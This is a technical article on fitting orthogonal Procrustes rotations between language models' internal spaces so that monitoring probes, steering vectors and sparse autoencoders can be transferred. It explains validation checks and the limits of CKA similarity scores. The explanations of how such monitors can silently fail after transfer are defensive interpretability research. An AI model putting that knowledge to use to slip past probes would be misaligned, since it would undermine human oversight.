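# Orthogonal alignment between independently trained representations: when it works and when it fails

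## Aligning the internal spaces of two models, and what safety tools need from it

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The list a layer computes for an input is the network's *representation* of that input, or its activation. In a language model of moderate size, the list has a fixed length of several thousand numbers, so each input becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions. Two networks trained separately on similar material represent the same input as points in two different spaces, and the coordinates of the two points usually look unrelated. Aligning the spaces means finding a rule that takes the first network's point for any input to the second network's point for the same input. Orthogonal alignment requires the rule to be an orthogonal map, which is a rigid rotation of the whole space,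 possibly combined with a reflection.

Researchers first used such maps to translate words between languages. The maps now matter for AI safety because several tools for monitoring and controlling language models consist of directions in a model's internal space. To use a direction from one model in another, we need a map between the two models' coordinates.

### Why the coordinates differ

Almost all current language models are transformers, and the representation of most interest in a transformer is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. It starts as the vector for a token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer reads from it through a matrix and adds the result of its computation back in.

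Training begins from random weights and scores only the model's output, so nothing reserves the seventeenth number in the residual stream for, say, whether the text is in French. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. In theory, then, a trained model has infinitely many rotated versions that perform equally well, and the random start largely determines which one a training run reaches. In practice, individual coordinates do carry some special significance. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

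Suppose two models each represent a request with two numbers. Model A gives (3, 2) for a request to write malware and (1, 1) for a request for a recipe, while model B gives (−2, 3) and (−1, 1). B's points are A's points rotated by a quarter turn, so the distance between the two requests is √5 in both models. A detector built for A that reads the first coordinate scores the malware 3 and the recipe 1. Applied to B, the same detector gives −2 and −1, which ranks the recipe as more dangerous. Rotating the detector by the same quarter turn makes it read B's second coordinate, which restores the scores of 3 and 1.

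Finding the rotation between two models requires *paired inputs*, which are inputs whose representations are known to correspond. These are easy to get for two language models, since any prompt can be given to both. It is harder to tell whether the two models' representations differ only by a rotation.

### How much a map may change

Researchers have a range of maps to choose from, and Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, arrange the usual ones in a hierarchy. From the most rigid to the freest, with nonlinear maps added at the end:

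| Map | Form | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorders the coordinates | all lengths, distances and angles, and the values of each single neuron |
| Orthogonal | y = Qx, where QᵀQ = I | all lengths, distances and angles |
| Orthogonal with one scale | y = aQx, where a > 0 | angles, and the ratios between distances |
| Invertible linear | y = Ax | the origin, straight lines and parallels |
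| Affine | y = Ax + b | straight lines and parallels |
| Nonlinear | y = f(x) | in general, none of these |

A permutation treats the two networks as having the same neurons in a different order. An orthogonal map need not match individual neurons, because each coordinate in the new space may mix all the old ones. This matters little where the axes are arbitrary, but it is a loss where they have a fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". A rotation would scramble the axes that made these vectors readable.

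The important step is from orthogonal to linear maps, because linear maps can also stretch the space. Every square matrix factors into a rotation, a stretch by separate amounts along perpendicular axes, and a second rotation (counting reflections as rotations). In an orthogonal map, every stretch factor equals one. In 4,096 dimensions, an orthogonal map still has about 8.4 million free parameters, compared with about 16.8 million for a linear map. But it can only rotate a cloud of points, so it cannot make a long, thin cloud round or bring distant points closer together.

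A less constrained map isn't always better, because it can succeed for uninteresting reasons. If there are no more paired inputs than dimensions, a linear map can usually match them exactly, whatever the second model is like. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved a related result, that any similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps is the same for every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as examples. They argue that a comparison of networks should ignore only rotation and overall scale, since the relative size of different directions is information.

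Kornblith and colleagues credit Raghu and colleagues with a serious argument for allowing any invertible linear map, not just an orthogonal one. If such a map distorts one layer's output, the next layer's weights can absorb the inverse distortion and the network computes the same function, which is a reason not to call the two networks different. The choice of map depends on the purpose. Someone asking whether two models arrange their concepts alike learns more from an orthogonal map, because it can fail to fit when the arrangements differ. Someone who only wants a working tool in the second model can use any map that delivers one, but a more flexible map has more parameters to fit and doesn't preserve angles and lengths.

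An orthogonal map requires the two spaces to have the same number of dimensions. The spaces of different models often differ in size, so the smaller one must be padded or the larger one trimmed.

### The idea comes from translating words

The method grew out of work on word vectors, which predate today's language models. A program assigns each word in a large body of text a single vector and adjusts the vectors until they help predict which words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as *school* and *university*, end up with vectors that are close together.

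Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors for several languages separately. They plotted the vectors for the numbers one to five in English and Spanish in two dimensions and rotated the plots by hand. The two arrangements looked much alike, as did those for animal names. They attributed the similarity to concepts that languages share because they are grounded in the real world, such as a cat being an animal smaller than a dog. If the arrangements match, a few known translations should be enough to determine a map from one language's vectors to the other's, and that map should then predict other translations.

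So they took the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language, obtained translations from Google Translate, and looked for the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the vector of a source word and zᵢ the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and picked the target word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result, the cosine being a measure of the angle between two vectors that disregards their lengths. They described the expected relation as "a rotation and scaling", but they placed no such restriction on W. It could stretch and shear as it liked, and could even join spaces of different dimension.

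The orthogonality restriction came two years later, for a different reason. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, noticed that the procedure used three inconsistent measures of closeness. Training compared words by inner product, which grows with the length of the vectors, while translation compared them by cosine, and fitting W used squared distance. They rescaled every word vector to length one throughout training, which makes the inner product equal to the cosine. W then had to keep the vectors at length one, so they required it to be orthogonal, because a square matrix that preserves the length of every vector is orthogonal.

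With that in place, the third measure also agrees with the other two, because for vectors of length one ‖Wx − z‖² equals 2 − 2(Wx)·z, so the smallest distance goes with the largest cosine. Xing and colleagues found W by taking a gradient step, replacing the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix (the one with all stretch factors set to one), and repeating. The Procrustes fit, a closed-form calculation, finds W in a single step. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) trace this method to work by Schönemann in 1966.

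This argument shows that a rotation is the consistent choice once all vectors have length one. It does not show that the English and Spanish spaces are rotated copies of each other, and later work found many languages and text collections for which that assumption is poor. Papers in this area often call two well-matched spaces "isomorphic", but as Marchisio and colleagues note, the word is used to mean only that the spaces are geometrically similar. The strict term is *isometric*, which means that corresponding points have the same distances and angles in both spaces.

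### Three tools made of directions

A *probe* reads a concept from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, which measure at many places without affecting what they measure. The simplest probe is a single direction w. It scores an activation h by the inner product w·h and flags it when the score passes a threshold. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, some more elaborate than this, to flag prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. The company now runs probes of this kind on user-facing versions of the model.

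A *steering vector* changes behaviour. In the version that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced, one records the activations for the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the second from the first, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it writes. A model given the opening "I hate you because" then continued with a declaration of love. The usual recipe today, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) states it, averages over many prompts:

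δ = (mean activation on positive prompts) − (mean activation on negative prompts)

h′ = h + αδ

where α sets the strength. If the positive prompts also happen to be longer than the negative ones, or differ in format, δ picks up that difference too. A steering vector can thus carry defects from its birthplace before anyone tries to move it.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features, each with its own direction, and rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present by taking the activation's inner product with that feature's detecting direction, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's own direction by that strength and adds the results to rebuild the original activation. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero for any given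 input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others relate to deception, power-seeking or security holes in code, which is why safety researchers want the dictionaries.

Each feature in an autoencoder has an encoder direction that detects it, like a probe, and a decoder direction that writes it, like a steering vector. To transfer the autoencoder to another model, a map must carry over both directions correctly.

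### Why carry a tool at all

Every new model has new coordinates, so every tool must be rebuilt or carried over. The original model is the *source* and the new one is the *target*. A tool of the same kind built directly in the target is the *native* tool, and it is the obvious standard for judging a carried-over one.

The case for transferring tools between models is strongest for sparse autoencoders, because training them takes so much computing power and storage. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its first public set, for the Gemma 2 models, used about 15% of the computing power used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. For the successor set, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*,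 Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) propose training the sparse autoencoder on a small model, then transferring it to a larger one with an affine map between their residual streams.

Training a probe takes little compute, but it requires labelled examples, and good examples take work to produce. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on attacks, multi-turn conversations, and harmless requests that closely resemble attacks. Fitting a map between models doesn't require labelled examples. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) fits its map on neutral text with no concept labels, so only the source model needs them. The saving is less clear for steering vectors, since Turner and colleagues can make one from two prompts. The better reason to transfer a steering vector is probably scientific. If a direction found in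 one model has the same effect in another, that is evidence that the two models encode the concept alike. Building a new vector from scratch in the second model would not provide that evidence.

### Finding a word and keeping a direction

Much of what researchers know about orthogonal maps comes from word translation, and those lessons apply only in part to carrying a direction from one model to another. In word translation, the map produces a vector and a search returns the nearest word, so an error doesn't affect the result as long as the right word is still nearest. Errors in a carried direction aren't corrected this way, because there is no list of valid directions to match it to.

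If a mapped word vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the correct translation's vector and no other word in the vocabulary scores above 0.5, the translation is still correct. A steering vector with the same cosine to the ideal one has only 36% of its squared length along the intended direction. The other 64% pushes the model in other directions, which may or may not be harmful. A probe with the same error adds unrelated variation to its score, and a threshold that was right in the source model may be wrong in the target. Mikolov and colleagues could skip a translation when the nearest word was too far from the mapped vector. Someone who transfers a probe has no similar warning and can detect the error only by testing the probe in the target model.

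In some ways, safety tools need less from an alignment than word translation does. Translation has to pick the right word from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand or more, whereas a probe only has to separate two classes, and a steering vector can still work despite a large error if the model happens to be insensitive to it. So a probe might still work after being transferred by a map that fails at word translation. But even a map that translates well might ruin a steering vector if the model is sensitive to the error that remains.

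Word embeddings are also points, but steering vectors and probes are not. A steering vector is a displacement between points, so any constant offset in the map cancels out. A probe turns points into scores, and Sadeghi and Becker show that it must be transferred with the transpose of the map from target to source. The two rules give the same vector when the map is orthogonal, but generally not when it stretches the space.

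Fitting W by least squares minimizes the total error over all pairs. That suits a dictionary, which is still useful if one entry in ten is wrong. But a safety tool may depend on one direction among thousands, along which activations hardly vary on ordinary text. A map could reproduce nearly all the variation in a model's activations and still lose the direction that a deception probe needs.

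## How a rotation is fitted and how to tell whether it fits

One standard matrix factorisation gives the best rotation between two sets of paired vectors. The calculation returns a rotation for any input, even two models that have nothing in common, so getting one is not evidence that the models match, and the fit needs careful checking afterwards.

### The Procrustes fit

Suppose that n paired inputs give the vectors x₁, …, xₙ in the source model and y₁, …, yₙ in the target, all with d coordinates. The first step is to centre both sets, which means subtracting the mean source vector from every xᵢ and the mean target vector from every yᵢ. A rotation keeps the origin fixed, so it could never account for a constant offset between the two clouds. The task is then to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

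Σ ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

The derivation below follows an appendix by Kornblith and colleagues. Each squared error ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖² expands to ‖Rxᵢ‖² + ‖yᵢ‖² − 2 yᵢ·(Rxᵢ). Because R preserves lengths, ‖Rxᵢ‖² equals ‖xᵢ‖². Only the last part depends on R, so minimising the total error is the same as maximising Σ yᵢ·(Rxᵢ).

Next, collect the pairs into a single d × d table, the cross-product matrix

M = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

whose entry in row j and column k adds up, over all pairs, the target's coordinate j times the source's coordinate k. The sum to maximise equals tr(MᵀR), where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. The factorisation of M into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation is its singular value decomposition, M = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal, with stretch factors s₁, …, s_d (the singular values) that are never negative. Since a trace doesn't change when its factors move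 round in a cycle,

tr(MᵀR) = tr(VSUᵀR) = tr(SZ) = s₁z₁₁ + … + s_d z_dd, where Z = UᵀRV

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix is larger than one. The sum therefore cannot exceed s₁ + … + s_d. It reaches that value when Z is the identity matrix, which happens when

R = UVᵀ

One computes M, factors it, discards the stretch and keeps the two rotations. The remaining error is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + … + s_d), where ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are the total squared lengths of the source and target vectors. If the map can also scale every vector by a single factor a, the best R stays the same, the best a is (s₁ + … + s_d)/‖X‖², and the remaining error falls to ‖Y‖² − (s₁ + … + s_d)²/‖X‖².

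### Two small examples

Rotating the four source points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) by 90° anticlockwise gives the target points (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both sets already have mean zero. The cross-product matrix has rows (0, −2) and (8, 0), and its singular values are 8 and 2. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the original 90° rotation. The remaining error is 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0. The rotation fits exactly even though the source cloud is twice as long as it is wide, because the target cloud has the same shape.

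Now let the source points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) correspond to (±3, 0) and (0, ±1). The target is the source stretched threefold along one axis. M is diagonal with entries 6 and 2, so the best rotation is to leave the points where they are. The total squared length of the target is 20, and the three kinds of map do as follows:

| Map | Best choice | Squared error left | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
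| Rotation | change nothing | 8 | 40% |
| Rotation with one scale | double both coordinates | 4 | 20% |
| Free linear map | triple the first coordinate | 0 | 0% |

More pairs of the same kind would not improve the rotation, because its error comes from the shape of the cloud of target points, and every extra pair would have the same mismatch.

### Scaling the vectors first

Researchers usually rescale the vectors before the fit, and some ways of rescaling change what a good fit means. Dividing all the vectors in a set by the same number is harmless. *Geometric Stability* (2026) describes the common version, which makes the total squared length of each set equal to one and then scores the fit from 0 to 1. This score equals the sum of the singular values, which is 0.89 for the stretched example. The square of the score, about 80% here, is the share of squared length that a rotation with a single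 scale factor explains.

Another option is to scale every vector to length one. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) does this before a Procrustes fit so that the fit minimises cosine distance, much as Xing and colleagues did for word vectors. This scaling discards any information in the lengths.

The riskier choice is to standardise each coordinate separately to unit variance, as *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) does by default. That is itself a stretch. Applied to the second example, it turns both sets into the same four points, and the rotation that failed before now fits perfectly. The combined map, from raw source to raw target, still triples one axis. So "a rotation fits" can mean rather different things in two papers, depending on what happened to the vectors beforehand. (Whitening goes further and evens out the spread in every direction. As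 *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) points out, whitening followed by Procrustes is the same as the older method of canonical correlation analysis.)

### Different widths and too few pairs

When the two models differ in width, the alternative to padding the shorter vectors with zeros is to keep the original widths, which makes M rectangular. The matrix UVᵀ, built only from the directions with non-zero singular values, then rotates one subspace onto another and sends anything orthogonal to the first subspace to zero. The two methods agree once the padded coordinates are removed, provided the pairs span the smaller space.

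Fixing a full rotation in 4,096 dimensions takes at least 4,097 pairs, because centred vectors add up to zero and so n pairs span at most n − 1 dimensions. With fewer pairs, some singular values are zero and the matching columns of U and V are arbitrary. Two programs could then return rotations that fit the pairs equally well but map vectors outside their span differently.

This matters only for directions outside the span. For example, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) align two models using one vector per word or class, the direction in a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to output that word or class. For video classifiers, they had only 318 actions to fit on in one dataset and 139 in another, which confines the rotation to at most 317 and 138 dimensions, respectively. They then steered one model with the rotated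 vectors of actions left out of the fit. Averaged over groups of model pairs, the intended action became the top prediction on 48–68% of clips, compared with at most 0.2% for a rotation fitted on mismatched actions.

### When an exact rotation exists

One can check whether two sets of vectors differ by a rotation without finding the rotation, by comparing their Gram matrices. The Gram matrix of a set of vectors has the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ in row i and column j. It has one row per input, so its size doesn't depend on the model's width. For centred vectors (padded with zeros if the widths differ), an orthogonal R with Rxᵢ = yᵢ for every i exists if and only if the two Gram matrices are equal.

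One direction is immediate. A rotation preserves inner products, so if R exists, yᵢ·yⱼ = (Rxᵢ)·(Rxⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ.

For the other direction, suppose the Gram matrices are equal, and define R by sending any weighted sum Σcᵢxᵢ to the sum Σcᵢyᵢ with the same weights. The squared length of such a sum depends only on the weights and the inner products:

‖Σcᵢyᵢ‖² = Σ cᵢcⱼ yᵢ·yⱼ = Σ cᵢcⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ = ‖Σcᵢxᵢ‖²

so R preserves lengths. The definition is also consistent. If two choices of weights give the same source point, their difference gives a source vector of length zero, hence a target vector of length zero, and both choices lead to the same target point. Should the vectors not fill the space, equally many directions are left over on each side, and any rotation between the leftovers completes R. With a scale a, the same argument applied to axᵢ changes the condition to yᵢ·yⱼ = a² xᵢ·xⱼ, so the Gram matrices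 need only be proportional.

In the stretched example, the inner product of (1, 0) with itself is 1 and that of its partner (3, 0) with itself is 9, while for (0, 1) and its partner both are 1. No single factor therefore turns one table of inner products into the other. The distances between points determine the centred Gram matrix and vice versa, so the theorem also implies that two isometric spaces can differ only by a rotation and a shift.

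Real models meet the condition only roughly. Murphy and Brostow compared the tables of cosines between words in language models from different families and found a correlation of 0.76, which is far above chance but low enough that a rotation could still leave substantial errors.

### Ridge maps, and what the constraint buys

The usual rival to the rotation is a ridge map, a free linear map W with a penalty on large entries. It minimises

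Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is also a closed formula,

W = M(C + λI)⁻¹, where C = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

Both methods start from the same M but treat its stretch differently. Procrustes sets all of M's singular values to one, while ridge divides M by C, the spread of the source. In the second example, C is twice the identity matrix, so with no penalty W has 6/2 = 3 and 2/2 = 1 on its diagonal, which is the desired stretch.

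In the first example, a ridge map with no penalty also recovers the quarter turn exactly. With λ = 2, it still turns the points by 90°, but it multiplies the long axis by 8/10 and the short one by 2/4. The penalty shrinks the map towards zero, most strongly along the directions where the source varies least. As Murphy and Brostow note, W approaches M/λ when the penalty is very heavy, and the orthogonal part of that matrix is the Procrustes rotation. But the ridge map also keeps the stretch factors of M.

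Noise in the source vectors has a similar effect even without a penalty. If a direction carries signal with variance σ² and independent noise with variance τ², least squares shrinks the true coefficient by the factor σ²/(σ² + τ²), so by half when the two are equal. This shrinkage lowers the expected error when predicting the target's activations, but it distorts a transferred probe or steering vector by tilting it towards the axes where the source varies a lot. A rotation cannot shrink any direction, but noise can still make the fitted rotation wrong.

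The rotation should do relatively well with few or noisy pairs, and the ridge map should do better as pairs accumulate if the spaces differ by a stretch. Murphy and Brostow's results mostly agree with this. With 318 fitting actions, the rotation had 98% of the ridge map's steering effect between video classifiers, and slightly more than 100% when both were transformers. Between language models, where they fitted the maps on 6,000 words, ridge was better at reproducing the side effects of steering, meaning the changes in the probabilities of all the other words. In late layers, the rank correlation with the side effects of the target's own vector was 0.78 for ridge and 0.72 for the rotation. However, video classifiers and language models are different kinds of model, so the number of pairs may not be the reason ridge did better.

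A rotation can also outperform other maps when data is plentiful. Puri and colleagues fitted five kinds of map, including Procrustes and linear regression, on half a million text sequences and tested them on another half million. Procrustes did best at finding matching features and at steering.

### Checking the fit

Error on the fitting pairs is nearly worthless as evidence, because even a rotation has enough free parameters to fit unrelated data to some extent. The error should at least be measured on pairs that were not used in the fit. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensible procedure for image models given different views of the same scene. It splits the data by scene, so that no scene appears in both halves, then uses only the training half to compute the means and variances for standardising and to fit the map. It reports the share of the target's variance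 that the map explains on the test half. For words, the equivalent precaution is to hold out whole stems, as Murphy and Brostow do, because fitting a map on *teach* makes *teacher* easy to predict.

A second check is to shuffle the pairs, so that each source vector has a random partner, and then refit the rotation. This shows how well the method can fit pairs that have no real correspondence. Shuffling only the test pairs while keeping the original map would not show this, because the map was never fitted to the random pairs. Murphy and Brostow's rotation between language models scored 0.77 on the 0-to-1 scale described above, measured on the words used to fit it. A rotation refitted to shuffled words still scored 0.40. In terms of squared length, that is roughly 59% explained against 16%. The real fit is clearly better than chance, but without the shuffled baseline, a reader could mistake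 a score of 0.40 for weak alignment.

When a rotation does poorly, comparing it with a well-tuned ridge map on held-out pairs helps to locate the problem. If ridge does much better, the spaces probably differ by a stretch. If both do badly, the relation may be nonlinear, there may be too few pairs, or the models may not share the information. The gap between the two maps can be small even when neither works well. When Murphy and Brostow steered between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text, the rotation had 84–85% of the ridge map's effect but only 20–23% of the effect of the target model's own vector.

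Another check is whether the singular values of the free map are all equal, as they would be for a rotation with one scale. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge maps between embeddings of the same sky objects in two astronomical surveys and found that the singular values were far from equal. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the singular values lay between 1.76 and 3.15, so a typical singular value differed from the average by a factor of between 6 and 23.

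They had independent evidence that the uneven stretch helped. A rotation with a single scale factor preserves the cosine between every pair of vectors, so it cannot change which objects are nearest neighbours by cosine. But the ridge map raised the overlap between the two surveys' neighbour lists from 2.2% to 4.2% on held-out objects, where chance is 0.3%.

Still, a wide spread of singular values is weaker evidence of a real stretch than it looks. Ridge shrinks the directions it cannot predict, and fitting the quarter turn with λ = 2 gave factors of 0.8 and 0.5 although the true map stretched nothing. Hoy and colleagues found that a median of 4.8% of the map's directions accounted for 90% of the improvement in neighbours, while the unevenness was spread over some 43% of them. Much of the unevenness may therefore not have affected the result. Zhang and colleagues warn that a large ratio of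 the largest singular value to the smallest can make probe transfer fail, because their transfer rule inverts the map.

None of these checks shows that a carried tool works. That requires a functional test, which uses the map for its intended job in the target model and measures the result. For a monitoring probe, the test compares its detection and false-alarm rates on labelled examples with those of a native probe. For a steering vector, it compares the change in the model's output with the changes produced by the native vector, a random direction and a vector carried by a shuffled map.

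Which map performs better can depend on the test. In the middle layers of language models, Murphy and Brostow's rotated vectors made the intended word the top prediction in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the ridge map. On side effects, the same ridge map scored better than the same rotation, 0.85 to 0.78. The rotation is therefore preferable if the only goal is to make the model say a particular word, but ridge is preferable if the intervention must also leave the rest of the model's behaviour as the native vector would.

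Which map steers better also depends on the strength of the intervention. When both maps were used to steer a vision–language model at the same strength, the ridge map scored 85% and the rotation 72%. With each map at its own best strength, the rotation scored 87% and the ridge map 84%.

### Why a similarity score is not enough

Functional tests take labels and effort, and it is tempting to use a similarity score in their place. The most popular is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. For centred vectors it is

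CKA = ‖M‖² / (‖C_X‖ ‖C_Y‖)

where C_X = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and C_Y = Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the cosine between the two Gram matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. By the theorem above, a CKA of exactly 1 therefore means that a rotation with one scale fits perfectly. The stretched example scores 0.78. The trouble is with values below 1, which are the only ones that occur in practice.

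The numerator of CKA, ‖M‖², is the sum of the squared singular values of M, while the Procrustes score uses the sum of the singular values themselves. When a set of vectors is compared with itself, the singular values are the variances along its main axes. An axis with 1% of the largest axis's variance then has 1% of that axis's weight in the Procrustes score and 0.01% in CKA. A concept that a model stores along a low-variance axis can therefore disappear without visibly changing CKA.

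Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed that similarity scores can miss the loss of useful information in the language model BERT. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, until each score changed by more than it normally differs between two training runs. CKA passed this threshold only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a sentiment probe had already fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance passed it after about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%, which is earlier but probably still too late for a safety team.

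CKA can also be low when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving one point in a large set far enough away brings the CKA between the original and altered sets close to zero. They also proved that shifting a whole class of points can lower CKA even when the same linear classifier still separates the classes with the same margin. In experiments, they raised or lowered CKA almost at will with little change in the networks' behavior.

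Having too few inputs can also inflate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of coordinates outgrows the number of inputs. For two unrelated sets of n Gaussian points in d dimensions, the expected score is about d/(d + n), so 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates would give roughly 0.89. Anyone who reports CKA for a language model should use a debiased version, which corrects this error but does not make CKA more sensitive to low-variance axes.

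Comparisons with functional tests support this worry. The standard test is model stitching, in which the early layers of one network feed the later layers of another through a fitted map. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) stitched two classifiers of particle jets at successive depths. Across those depths, CKA between the classifiers rose from 0.76 to 0.93, but the stitched network's retained performance stayed flat and its rejection of background events remained below half that of the better classifier. *KLAS* (2026) found a correlation of 0.28 between CKA and the performance of stitched networks. For a score that uses the task's labels, the correlation was 0.84, but it fell to 0.19 when the labels were shuffled.

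CKA does not take the task into account, so it treats all variation of equal size as equally important. It also gives a single symmetric number, which can't show whether a map works in one direction but not the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that two representations should be called functionally similar only if there is a good map in each direction. Someone moving a probe from an old model to a new one needs only one of those maps, and has to test that one.

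## Why two networks might differ by little more than a rotation

A rotation fitted between two language models from different families can map steering vectors from one to the other, although nobody trained the models to match. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the transformer architecture, the training objective, the optimiser and the world that the training data describe. Not all of these explanations predict a rotation, and some do not constrain how two models' representations relate.

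### Normalisation and the choice of basis

A transformer layer normalises the residual stream before reading it. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, among many others, use RMSNorm, which rescales every vector to the same length,

n(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains can move into the next weight matrix, so they can be left aside for now.

Suppose we replace every residual vector h by Bh, where B is an invertible matrix, and adjust the weights to keep the model's outputs the same. Without normalisation, any such B would work, because the surrounding weights could compensate for it. With RMSNorm, written n, the weights that read from the residual stream receive n(Bh). They can undo the change only if there is a fixed matrix L with n(Bh) = L n(h) for every h.

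A rotation Q meets this condition because it preserves lengths, so n(Qh) = Q n(h) and L is Q. A stretch does not meet it, as in a two-dimensional example where B triples the first coordinate and n scales vectors to length one. Applying B and then n leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so L would have to be the identity. But B maps (1, 1) to (3, 1), which n scales to (0.95, 0.32), where the identity would require (0.71, 0.71).

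In the general case, the vectors n(h) cover the whole sphere of radius √d, and n(Bh) always lies on that sphere too, so L preserves lengths and must be orthogonal. The condition also means that Bh points in the same direction as Lh for every h, so L⁻¹B sends every vector to a multiple of itself. Only a multiple of the identity does this, so B = cL. Murphy and Brostow state that RMSNorm permits only a rotation with one scale factor. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this freedom to compress language models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested it directly by multiplying a random rotation into every matrix of a 200-million-parameter model. The test loss changed by much less than it does between two random starts.

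LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), so the model as written no longer allows arbitrary rotations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as a mean subtraction followed by RMSNorm. Because the subtraction is linear, the paper merges it into the preceding weights, which restores full rotational freedom.

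The RMSNorm gains matter for anyone who refers to individual coordinates. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains are left in the normalization layers, the only orthogonal changes that preserve the model are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. Other orthogonal changes would be possible only among coordinates whose gains match each other in every layer, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

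The argument above concerns a single model. It shows that the angle between two directions in a model doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, so it is sensible to compare angles across models. But each model's own normalisation fixes its angles, so they can differ between models. If model A places two concepts 80° apart and model B places them 60° apart, no rotation can reconcile them.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether normalisation explains why rotations work. They replaced LayerNorm in a small vision transformer with Dynamic Tanh, which passes each coordinate through a squashing function, and the rotation did as well relative to the ridge map as it had with LayerNorm. This is some evidence against normalisation as the cause, but the test is not clean. Dynamic Tanh permits only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, so the replacement tightened the constraint on how the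 networks could differ instead of removing it.

### What the training objective fixes

An identifiability theorem shows that all models which reach the optimum of some objective agree up to a certain kind of map. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The model scores token t by the inner product uₜ·h of an output vector uₜ with the final representation h. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h by Ah and every uₜ by (A⁻¹)ᵀuₜ leaves all the scores unchanged. Cross-entropy alone therefore determines the representation at best up to an invertible linear map.

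Murphy and Brostow cite Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) for the result that a linear map is all that remains open. The core of the argument takes two models of width d that give every token the same probability on every input. Differences between log-probabilities must then agree:

(uₛ − uₜ)·h(x) = (u′ₛ − u′ₜ)·h′(x)

If we choose d pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, and stack these vectors as the rows of matrices D and D′, then D h(x) = D′ h′(x). So h′(x) = D′⁻¹D h(x), and the matrix D′⁻¹D is the same for every input.

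The result is stronger if both models end with RMSNorm, because their final representations then all have the same length. D′⁻¹D therefore preserves the length of each representation, and if the representations point in enough different directions, only an orthogonal matrix does that. Two such models with identical predictions would differ by a rotation at the last layer.

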